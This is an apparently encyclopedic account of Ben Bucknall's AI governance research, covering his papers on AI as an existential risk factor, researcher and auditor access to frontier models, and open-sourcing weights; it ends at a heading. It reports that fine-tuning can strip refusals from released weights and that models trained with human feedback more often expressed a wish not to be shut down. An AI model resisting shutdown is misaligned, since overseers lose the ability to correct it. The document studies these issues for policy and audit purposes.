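# Ben Bucknall: career and research in AI governance

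## Education, research posts and first publication

Ben Bucknall, who has also published as Benjamin S. Bucknall, is a researcher at the University of Oxford who works on the technical side of AI governance. AI governance is the study and practice of how governments, companies and other institutions steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Bucknall trained in mathematics and computational science, and most of his papers address questions that policymakers would need technical experts to answer. One example is what outside testers need to see and be able to do for a legally required test of an AI model before its release to be informative. In a conference talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) attributed the need for this kind of work to a disconnect between "policy aspirations and technical reality", though he thought the gap had narrowed in recent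 years.

His work mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. His first long study of them, written in 2023, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it, so companies that worry about misuse or competitors tend to keep them secret and sell access through a website or a programming interface. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. A company can fine-tune a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone else who obtains the weights can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning.

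Bucknall has held posts at three institutions that work on these problems. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches AI policy and trains people to work on it. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives frameworks for third-party compliance reviews as an example of its researchers' output. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a research group at the University of Oxford that also brings officials and experts together. Its *Autumn Newsletter* describes one such closed-door meeting, in New Delhi before India's 2026 AI summit. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and advises the rest of government on them.

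### Degrees and posts

Bucknall has master's degrees in mathematics from Durham and in computational science from Uppsala in Sweden, according to his fullest biography, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Ben Bucknall*. The page doesn't give a year for either degree. In August 2022, when his address was still Uppsala, he and Dori-Hacohen published his first paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*.

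He had done the work for that paper as a research intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. An existential risk is, roughly, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The Observatory tries to reduce the risk from AI through media work, events, research and policy advice, which its director, Otto Barten, describes as "informing the public debate". The internship was probably in 2021, since many of the web pages in the paper's reference list were accessed on 26 August 2021, and it may have taken place during his Uppsala degree.

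His biographers usually put a second research internship next, at the Krueger AI Safety Lab in Cambridge. David Krueger was then an assistant professor leading a group on deep learning, AI safety and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them), according to the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). Bucknall and Krueger both worked on a 2023 paper about the hazards of fine-tuning, so the internship may well have taken place that year. If so, it could have come before or after Bucknall's first period at GovAI.

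Bucknall's first spell at GovAI was a Winter Fellowship, in which people early in their careers spend three months on a supervised research project in AI governance, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up*. His project became a white paper on the access outside researchers need, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). The paper came out in October 2023, so the fellowship was probably in the winter of 2022–23. His supervisor, Robert Trager, had posts at GovAI, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose staff list now names him as co-director. Bucknall later joined that initiative as an affiliate.

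After the fellowship he became a Research Scholar at GovAI. Oxford Talks' *Ben Bucknall* lists him in that post on 16 October 2024, when he spoke alongside Trager at an Oxford event for people interested in technical AI governance. While a scholar he also led student projects for the Oxford Group on AI Policy, in which students worked in teams of two to five for five to ten hours a week. The two topics he offered were structured access, which means letting people use or study a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them its weights, and an AI version of the secure rooms in which governments handle classified material. Both are early versions of questions that recur in his later papers.

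He also worked as a technical adviser at the UK AI Security Institute, either afterwards or at the same time. He is now studying for a doctorate (DPhil) in engineering science at Oxford. He is also listed as a mentor at MATS, a training programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced researchers.

Neither Bucknall nor his employers have explained, in the biographies or the papers, why he moved from mathematics to existential risk and then to AI governance. In the 2025 talk, he explains why he thinks the work matters, but not why he took it up.

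### Conflicts between the biographies

Institutional pages differ on Bucknall's current role. The Oxford Martin School's *Ben Bucknall* lists him as a GovAI Research Scholar and an affiliate of the Oxford initiative who "advises the UK Government on risk management for AI". His GovAI profile covers his research, degrees and Cambridge internship but gives no current post. The initiative's own page lists him as a doctoral student, with his roles at GovAI and the UK institute in the past. MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall* does the same, but adds that he held those roles "until recently". None of these pages is dated.

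Dated documents favour the description of Bucknall as a doctoral student. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risk that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, lists him in the writing group under "University of Oxford" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The full report of February 2026 gives the same affiliation and names him as one of three chapter leads (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated July 2026, also places him at Oxford, among more than a hundred contributors (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The initiative and MATS both use the name "AI Security Institute", which the British body, previously the AI Safety Institute, took only in February 2025, so their present text cannot be older than that.

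The School's page looks out of date, but it shows that Bucknall held the GovAI post and the Oxford affiliation at the same time for a while. The advice to the UK government probably refers to his job at the institute. The CSAuthors bibliography *Ben Bucknall* gives this some support, since it lists a paper on AI companies' safety frameworks, a subject close to risk management, under March 2025.

The start of his doctorate is harder to date. The Oxford event listing of October 2024 gives only GovAI as his affiliation, and the documents from November 2025 onwards give only the University of Oxford, which suggests that he started between those dates. However, the listing may not have included every post he held, and "University of Oxford" could describe an affiliate of the initiative as well as a student.

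Two of his co-authors had leading roles in the later work. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, led *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which compares what policymakers ask for in EU, US and Chinese policy documents with the technical tools that exist. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who was at MIT until at least February 2026 and has since moved to Harvard, was a lead writer of the Singapore document.

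### The 2022 paper: present-day AI as an existential risk factor

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers into AI safety work, put Bucknall in touch with Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose laboratory studies threats to the information ecosystem. The two presented *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor* at SafeAI 2022, a research workshop. The full paper, with Bucknall as first author and Dori-Hacohen as senior author, followed in August at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society held that year in Oxford.

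Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote the paper to connect two groups of researchers who seldom discussed each other's subject. Researchers on existential risk from AI mostly asked what would happen if the goals of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human in every domain, conflicted with ours. Those who studied the harms of existing AI, such as discrimination and surveillance, rarely asked whether those harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe. They argued that such harms could, even without AGI.

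The argument relies on the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord defined an existential risk as one "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes permanent dystopia and unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or weakens our response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The standard example is war between great powers. Most such wars would leave humanity's future intact, but one could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent worse ones.

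The authors then used two approaches to look for ways existing or clearly forthcoming AI could act as this kind of factor.

The first concerns power. AI can change relations between states, between states and corporations, and between states and their own citizens. As an example of corporate power, the paper cites a dispute in February 2021 over Australia's proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook responded by restricting Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The paper also ranks Alphabet, Google's parent, as the 54th-richest country by comparing its annual revenue of $183 billion with countries' GDP. The authors call that comparison conservative, but it isn't really, since GDP counts only the value a country adds and revenue counts everything a company takes in. The Australian dispute supports the point well enough without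 it. For citizens, the worry is that surveillance through facial recognition and predictive policing could help a repressive government make itself permanent. Under Ord's definition, a permanent global tyranny would already be an existential catastrophe.

The second route is through information. Search engines and social networks use AI to choose what people see, and their owners tune it for attention and advertising revenue. The paper argues that this increases polarisation and false beliefs, and that a divided, misinformed public copes worse with any danger that requires people to act together. It cites COVID-19 as evidence, because masks, quarantines and vaccination all depended on trust, and conspiracy theories spread on social media during the pandemic. It makes a similar case about climate change. The paper also includes cybersecurity under this heading, but argues that it raises existential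 risk only by altering relations between states.

The path from an AI arms race to nuclear war shows how the reasoning works. It goes like this:

1. AI shifts the balance between states, or people come to believe that it does. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that America's technological lead was under threat. China had published a plan in 2017 to become a leading AI power.
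2. That belief encourages a sense of being in a race. On this step the authors are careful: a movement of power towards Asia need not be bad in itself. The fear of it is enough.
3. Racing states find it harder to coordinate, have less reason to take safety precautions, and feel pressure to invest in lethal autonomous weapons. Over a decade or two this could settle into an "AI cold war".
4. If two of the racing states have nuclear weapons and the rivalry turns military, a first strike becomes more likely. Cyber capabilities could add to the danger, if one side gets better at protecting its own intelligence or at getting into the other's.
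5. Nuclear war could bring on a nuclear winter, with widespread famine and, at the extreme, human extinction.

The early steps had some evidence behind them in 2022, and a body of climate research supports the last. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which has the least support. In the paper's summary diagram, the arrows from an arms race lead to unaligned AGI and to the diversion of resources from other dangers. The arrow to nuclear risk comes from war between great powers instead, so the race has to turn into something close to a war before the nuclear part of the argument applies. For a detailed treatment of AI and nuclear stability, the paper refers readers to other work, including a three-volume study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

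A little notation, which is not in the paper, makes it easier to see what is missing. Write R for an arms race and N for a nuclear catastrophe, and assume that AI affects N only by way of R. Then the risk AI adds along this path is

(increase in P(R) due to AI) × (P(N given R) − P(N given no R)).

The authors give reasons to think both terms are above zero, but they don't estimate either. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they point out that a very small reduction in the chance of extinction can have enormous expected value, so they think an improbable path deserves study. That seems right, but it applies equally to every other improbable path to extinction, so it doesn't help decide which to study first. They also set aside the good AI might do, such as helping to deal with the same dangers, and say they are not assessing the net effect, so a reader could accept every step and still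 believe that AI lowers existential risk overall.

They did attempt a rough ranking. AI's effect on relations between states affected five of their six sources of existential risk, the most of any effect they considered, and they singled it out as particularly important for future research. Its effect on relations between states and citizens affected only the sixth, a stable repressive regime. The five are presumably nuclear weapons, pandemics and biotechnology, climate change, natural disasters and unaligned AGI. They describe direct links from relations between states only to nuclear weapons, biological risks and AGI. Climate change and natural disasters seem to be included because a race between states would distract governments from all other problems, including asteroids.

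Counting arrows also treats all the sources as equal, but Ord's estimates for them differ widely. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten for unaligned AI and one in ten thousand for all natural risks together. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledged that any such comparison depends on the size of each factor and each risk, and they called deductions from the diagram "speculative at best". They thought numerical estimates would help but would also be speculative.

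Since 2022, the evidence has grown fastest for the risk that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The paper gave this possibility only a few sentences and called it "admittedly speculative". Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann wrote that AI had surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. This evidence only partly supports the paper's thesis. Benchmark scores do not show that AI could enable an actual attack. These models are also far stronger than any available when Bucknall was an intern, and the paper claimed that its argument did not need to assume future capabilities.

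Bucknall returned to the subject of rival states in 2025, when he and several colleagues published a paper on the areas of AI safety research in which geopolitical rivals could cooperate. The Singapore document cites his work for the view that research on managing AI's risks is often in the interest of competing countries and companies.

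## What access outside researchers need to AI models

Keeping a model's weights secret makes misuse harder, but it also prevents independent researchers from examining the model properly. In their 2023 white paper, Bucknall and Trager tried to work out how much access researchers need, so that companies could give them only that much.

Toby Shevlane wrote in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (2022) that a company loses control over a model's use if it publishes the model for anyone to download, but that outsiders can't learn whether the model is safe if the company shares nothing. He proposed structured access as a middle way. Bucknall and Trager adopted his definition of it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", set up "through technical and often bureaucratic means". The controls should prevent harmful use, intended or not, and stop users from getting round the restrictions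 by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane's example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers sent it text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program use another, while the model stayed with OpenAI. OpenAI could forbid a use such as targeted political advertising, watch for it and cut off anyone who broke the rule.

Shevlane left open how deep this access could go before someone could use it to steal the model. Bucknall and Trager proposed "minimal sufficient access", the least that a given piece of research requires. A company can apply that rule only if it knows what access different kinds of research require, and in 2023 little work had been done on this. Trager suggested and supervised the project. Bucknall, then on his GovAI fellowship, set its direction, analysed the literature, interviewed the researchers and wrote the report.

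### Five kinds of access

The white paper sorts the ways of working with a language model into five categories, which together contain 19 forms of access.

- Sampling means sending a model prompts and collecting its responses automatically. It can also include seeing the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers had used GPT-3's API to measure how truthful its answers were.
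- Fine-tuning, in this scheme, includes training on example answers and training by reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for better responses. One interviewee wanted to compare the effects of these two methods on OpenAI's models, but the API allowed only training on examples.
- Inspecting means looking at a model's internals, such as its weights or its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. A researcher can train a small classifier, or "probe", to tell from the activations whether the model is processing a true statement.
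- Modifying means changing the internals while the model runs. To find out what one component does, a researcher can set it to zero and see how the output changes.
- "Meta" access covers information and artefacts, including training data, snapshots from earlier in training and families of related models. Before testing a model on a published set of questions, for example, a researcher would want to check that the questions were not in its training data, since the model may have memorised the answers.

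Researchers can sometimes modify a model when they can't inspect it. They can switch off a component without knowing its original values, or train a probe on activations they never see. So a company could, in principle, run some of these experiments for outsiders without showing them the model's internal values.

### The literature analysis

Bucknall collected his sample between 3 and 7 April 2023. He started with the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, filtered them for relevance, and added relevant papers that cited them. This gave him 66 papers, 30 from the initial search and 36 from the citations. The table shows how their authors got access to the models they studied. "Internal" means the authors or their organisation had built the model.

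| Authors | Internal | API | Open models | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Academia | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Industry and academia | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Access also varied by subject. None of the 19 papers on alignment used an API. They used internal or open models, and almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning. The 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, made the most use of inspecting and modifying models. Five of the six papers that relied only on an API were evaluations, which test what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

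The sample can't show how common each kind of access was across the field, because Bucknall began with five developers' own output, which guaranteed a large share of industry papers. The contrast between industry and academic authors is more informative because it compares what each group did within the sample, but it relies on only 18 academic papers. The robustness category, on how well models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs, has only seven.

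A bigger problem is that published papers cover only the research that access allowed, not the research it prevented. The alignment papers may have used no APIs because alignment research needs more than an API can offer, or just because the APIs of the time lacked features that a company could easily have added. The finding on evaluations has the same weakness, since evaluators who have only sampling access will publish only evaluations that need no more than that.

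### What the interviews added

Bucknall also interviewed 12 researchers, mostly for about half an hour each, and asked about work they had been unable to do. Eight had their main post in academia, though two of them were on sabbatical at companies. The other four worked for private AI firms. The white paper draws four findings from the papers and interviews.

Limited access stops some projects. Seven of the eight academics said access influenced which research they pursued, and none of the industry researchers said so. One academic wanted to study how models handle variable names, as in "let X denote sunflowers". GPT-4 could do this easily, but the researcher couldn't look inside it, and the open models they could look inside weren't good enough at the task to be worth studying. This example is the white paper's best evidence for its main claim, because it describes research that didn't happen.

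Researchers can conclude less from their results when they lack information about a model. A writer using the name janus attributed an odd pattern in an OpenAI model's outputs to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but learned after publishing that the model had probably never been trained that way. An interviewee raised a more worrying case, in which Anthropic researchers found that models trained with human feedback more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. How alarming that is depends on whether the training data encouraged it, and outsiders couldn't see the data.

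Basic sampling was enough for many evaluations in 2023, but it might not be enough for later models. One interviewee saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in tests that used only inputs and outputs. Others thought that more capable models could misbehave in more ways, which would call for deeper tests.

The last finding concerns interpretability, on which the interviewees disagreed. They all thought mature techniques would be valuable for checking whether a model is safe, and that existing ones were not ready. One imagined finding a "truthfulness network" that evaluators could look for in any new model, but called the idea "pretty pie-in-the-sky". Another compared the field to neuroscience, which they said had made little progress in 30 years on how the brain works, and expected more from asking models to explain themselves in ordinary language. A third wanted access to the internals for studying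 deception because it would give evidence "independent of what the model says". The disagreement seems to depend on this last point, because a model's own explanations can't settle whether it is deceiving its evaluators.

The interviews only partly make up for the weakness of the literature analysis. Six of the 12 interviewees worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability. None worked on robustness, so the white paper's account of what that field needs depends on the seven papers. All the evidence also predates current models. Bucknall collected the papers a few weeks after GPT-4 came out, and he excluded work mainly about reinforcement learning, which has since become a much larger part of how companies train language models.

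### The proposed research API

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs, which would give approved researchers more information and control than ordinary customers get. They asked for five features in addition to extensive sampling.

The first is information about the model: which version a researcher is using, roughly how large it is, how the company fine-tuned it and what data went into its training. The authors would give this only to the most trusted researchers, on condition that they didn't pass it on. They admit that this condition could stop researchers from publishing results that depend on the information. That is a serious drawback, since the information is supposed to help outsiders reach conclusions that others can check.

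The second is access to output probabilities and to the settings that control sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the usual formula for turning the scores into probabilities is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens j, and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the output is. Near T = 0 the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, less likely tokens appear more often. Suppose that a model has a one in a thousand chance of starting its answer with a particular harmful token. A researcher who can see that probability needs one query to find it. Someone who can only sample needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the token even once.

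They also wanted developers to keep old versions available so that others could repeat an experiment. One interviewee complained that OpenAI would swap models halfway through a study without telling anyone. Fine-tuning should include at least training on examples, and developers should explain the method. Two interviewees suspected that OpenAI's service adjusted only a small part of the model, and one had designed a comparison based on that guess. The last feature is access to model families, which are sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Researchers can use them to tell what causes a difference in behaviour.

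The proposed API would not let researchers inspect or modify a model's internals, because Bucknall and Trager thought the internals were too sensitive and interpretability methods too immature. That was reasonable in 2023, since their interviewees didn't know how to apply those methods to the largest models. But it means that interpretability researchers, who need access most, would gain the least from the API. The case for leaving internals out also gets weaker as the methods improve.

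Even modest access carries some risk. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a better one's outputs, and someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. Knowing a model's size could encourage rivals to build one as large. The authors suggested three ways to manage this:

- Companies could give deeper access to researchers who had earned more trust, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research would weigh each project's costs and benefits.
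- They could use technical privacy tools. In a scheme from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds such tools, an auditor writes test code using a mock version of the system, and the code then runs remotely on the real one.
- An independent organisation could stand between developers and researchers and enforce the rules.

None of these was a finished design. Someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and Bucknall and Trager warned that an intermediary could break competition law or give the leading companies even more power. Bucknall's later work discussed the harder case of auditors, who may need to keep their tests secret from the company as well.

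### What developers offered in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes for outside safety researchers, but these programmes mostly provide credits, which don't let a researcher do anything that a paying customer can't. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months on its publicly available models, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, but that programme doesn't include access to nonpublic or experimental models. The credits do help with the expense of getting statistically significant results through an API, a problem that a doctoral student raised in an interview with Bucknall.

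Developers have a mixed record on the white paper's recommendations, and OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning. In August 2023 its customers could fine-tune only the base GPT-3 models, using example answers. OpenAI later extended the service to newer models and added reinforcement learning, which none of the three developers in Bucknall's 2023 catalogue (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) had offered. By May 2026, according to a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, customers could use only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. That month OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The software company Tessl notes that business customers can still fine-tune Google's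 Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services.

OpenAI sells dated versions of its models and promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available one, though notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks. This should prevent the unannounced swaps that the interviewee complained about, but the recommendation was to keep old models available, which OpenAI doesn't generally do. It scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and the first version of GPT-5 for 11 December, 16 months after its release. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a researcher's $1,000 in credits is unlikely to cover that.

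The evidence on output probabilities is older. In August 2023, OpenAI showed customers the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens, while Anthropic and Google showed none. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, still gave five as OpenAI's limit a year later. A list of five could easily omit the harmful token in the example above.

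Customers can choose between models of different sizes, such as OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna, which replace the standard, mini and nano versions of GPT-5. But a choice of sizes isn't enough to make a model family in Bucknall and Trager's sense, because researchers would also need to know that the models had the same training. Harrington and Vermeulen found that leading developers gave no access to training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons, and the credit programmes don't provide it either.

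In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations between users and Claude, a kind of data that the white paper didn't call for. The researchers came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* explains, a researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. The raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers. The company could review the findings for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish results that embarrassed it.

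This was structured access in practice, and keeping the data hidden made errors hard to catch. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI, but its users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided whether it can expand it.

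Much larger schemes help academics use AI in their own research. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project (*Expanding support for scientists*). These schemes may be very useful to a biologist, but this kind of access differs from access for studying the models themselves.

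The same distinction came up in the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026. Its author worried that outsiders would fall behind because companies' own staff could use stronger models that were not yet released or never would be. The author didn't expect a lack of fine-tuning to matter much for people who only wanted to use AI in their work. One commenter replied that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more for people who study AI. The commenter also expected companies to eventually build safer interfaces for both, so they could rely less on trusting their own employees, and thought this would make outside access cheaper to provide.

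Other commenters complained about safeguards, which the white paper hardly discussed. One said that restrictions on cybersecurity requests had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations apply for special access for cybersecurity work, which is the closest match to the trust-based access the white paper describes. A commenter knew of no equivalent for research on AI itself.

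### Documented influence on policy

The clearest sign that the white paper reached government is indirect and predates its publication. In June 2023 four GovAI researchers answered a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. Their *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) cited Bucknall's forthcoming paper for the idea of a secure research API and for the point that some audits need deeper access than an API provides. They recommended that the government support such an API, with access levels based on trust, and connect it to the National AI Research Resource, a planned public facility for AI research. Bucknall was not one of the four, and GovAI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy* attributes the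 views to them rather than to the organisation.

In the section of its March 2024 report on outside access, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the NTIA wrote that APIs could reduce the security risks of giving researchers access. It cited the GovAI comment in a footnote as an example, quoting its line on access tiers. The NTIA didn't cite the white paper itself, and the passage doesn't recommend that anyone build a research API. The agency had received about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Bucknall's idea therefore reached a US government report only as supporting material, through a submission written by other people.

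The link to the white paper is more direct outside government. Harrington and Vermeulen cited it when discussing stable model versions and the access that interpretability requires, and made their own case for an independently run access programme.

There is no comparable evidence that the white paper changed what developers do. Some developers' programmes resemble its proposals, but Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* dates the company's special access for selected researchers to 2022, the year before Bucknall and Trager published the white paper.

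## Access for auditors, and its security and privacy problems

The 2023 white paper examined what access researchers wanted for their own projects. An audit is harder to get right because other people must be able to rely on the result even if they don't trust the company that built the model. The auditor needs enough access to find the problems, and the company must not be able to influence the findings.

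A month after the white paper, Bucknall and nine co-authors took up the second requirement in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023). The paper sets out six conditions for useful outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Its cautionary example is Enron, whose auditors missed a huge fraud partly because they weren't independent of the company's managers. The paper's most important point for Bucknall's later work is that whoever controls access can veto the scrutiny. It argues that companies should give up some control over who the auditors are, who pays them, what they may test and who hears the results.

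### Three kinds of audit access

Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals, such as its weights and activations, and work on them directly, for instance by fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "outside-the-box" in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing, along with "grey-box" for partial access to the internals.

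Suppose a bank plans to use a language model to recommend which loan applications to approve, and an auditor has to find out whether the model treats immigrants worse than other applicants.

With black-box access, the auditor could write 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's birthplace. If the model makes the same recommendation within every pair, the auditor can be 95% confident that it treats fewer than about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, of such pairs differently. But this holds only for applications like those tested. If the model penalises immigrants only when they mention sending money abroad, and no test application mentions it, the auditor will miss the problem. If 50 pairs do get different recommendations, the auditor has proved there is a problem but doesn't know its cause.

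White-box access would let the auditor check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the applicant's birthplace. If several good probes find none, the auditor has some reason to expect equal treatment even on untested applications, though a better probe might have found something. If the probes do find a trace, it may not affect the recommendation, so the auditor would have to alter that part of the model and see whether the recommendation changes.

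The company's records could also show that the training examples came from loan officers who rejected immigrants more often, or that the company's own staff found the bias last year and masked it with a filter. The auditor would know where to look, but would still have to test the finished model to learn how it behaves.

### The case for deeper access

Stephen Casper and Carson Ezell organised and did most of the writing for the 2024 paper, which has 21 authors. Bucknall worked mainly on the definitions of access, the part about security and the closing discussion. The argument has six premises:

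1. Governments are counting on audits to find harms and explain automated decisions. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of software used in hiring.
2. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading models had been black-box, with a little documentation.
3. Black-box tests miss too much. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the result. They can't test a model separately from the filters around it, and a model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached it.
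4. White-box access helps with all of this. Automated searches for failures work better when they can use the internals, and fine-tuning can reveal whether a capability that the company tried to remove is still there.
5. Outside-the-box access helps auditors choose better tests and trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it.
6. Companies can grant both kinds of access without much extra risk of leaks.

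Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that audits meant to be more searching need deeper access. The first conclusion seems hard to dispute. The second is right as a comparison, but they also call white-box access necessary for rigour, which goes too far, because a black-box test is enough to prove that a model has a serious flaw. Black-box tests are bad at showing that a model has no such flaw. White-box methods are better at this but far from conclusive, and Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model's workings thoroughly.

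Companies object mainly to the sixth premise, because they fear leaks. The authors proposed three kinds of protection. Auditors could run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, which would extend the research API in the white paper. They could work on site in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. The law could also hold them to confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, as it does financial auditors. The authors added that a company's own staff may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them.

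This answers the objection in principle, but an interface can still leak enough to reconstruct the weights, as the white paper had warned. The later paper described the design of a secure and flexible interface as an unsolved problem. It also left open whether companies could hold visiting auditors to their promises as firmly as they hold employees.

### The case against publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights would give every auditor white-box access that no company could revoke. Bucknall worked on two 2023 papers that explain why this could be a bad idea for the most capable models.

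He wrote the first as an intern with Alan Chan, an AI researcher then in Montreal, and David Krueger. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) starts from the falling cost of fine-tuning. One technique had cut the number of parameters to train in GPT-3 by a factor of about ten thousand. Other research aimed to let many people share the cost by pooling their computers or combining models they had fine-tuned separately.

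Chan and Bucknall, who contributed equally, saw two dangers in cheaper fine-tuning. It could lower the cost of an attack for small groups that already want to carry one out. It could also let many developers, some of them anonymous, make highly capable models, and nobody might be able to test them all. They thought cheaper fine-tuning would help defenders too, but would help attackers more overall, though they admitted "substantial uncertainty" about how the balance changes as models improve. They treated risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability but analysed only hazard, so they did not show that total risk would rise. They called for work on safeguards that survive fine-tuning and did not propose a ban on releasing weights.

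The second paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), came closer to recommending a policy. It concluded that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". Bucknall was one of more than 20 authors and, according to a note, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so the paper is weaker evidence of his own views.

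Their main argument is that open-source software is a poor guide to open AI models. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, developers can usually fix it completely and send out an update that users want. A flaw in a model is often hard to locate and harder to remove. Users may also refuse a safety update because it stops the model from doing something they like, and no one can recall weights that are already public. They concluded that openness would favour attackers, but called this tentative because the balance varies with the model and its uses.

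Both papers acknowledge strong arguments for releasing models openly. Seger and colleagues thought that open-sourcing had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, by letting outsiders check the work, speeding up progress and spreading control. Chan and colleagues noted that some research needs fine-tuning, that a large company might never make versions of models in minority languages, and that leaving capable AI to states and corporations is dangerous.

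Giving auditors deep access while keeping weights from the public is a consistent position, but it leaves the company in control of access and able to veto it. The ASPIRE paper raised this concern and proposed that governments require access for qualified scrutineers.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, treated all this as a single question of who should get which kind of access to which parts of a model. They argued that mistakes could be hard to reverse, whether too much access permanently spreads an unsafe model or too little blocks safety research and concentrates power. Their most useful proposal was to test the same model under different kinds of access and measure how its capabilities and resistance to misuse change. They reported no such measurements themselves, and complained that most of the debate relied on theoretical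 risks and benefits.

### Mutual privacy

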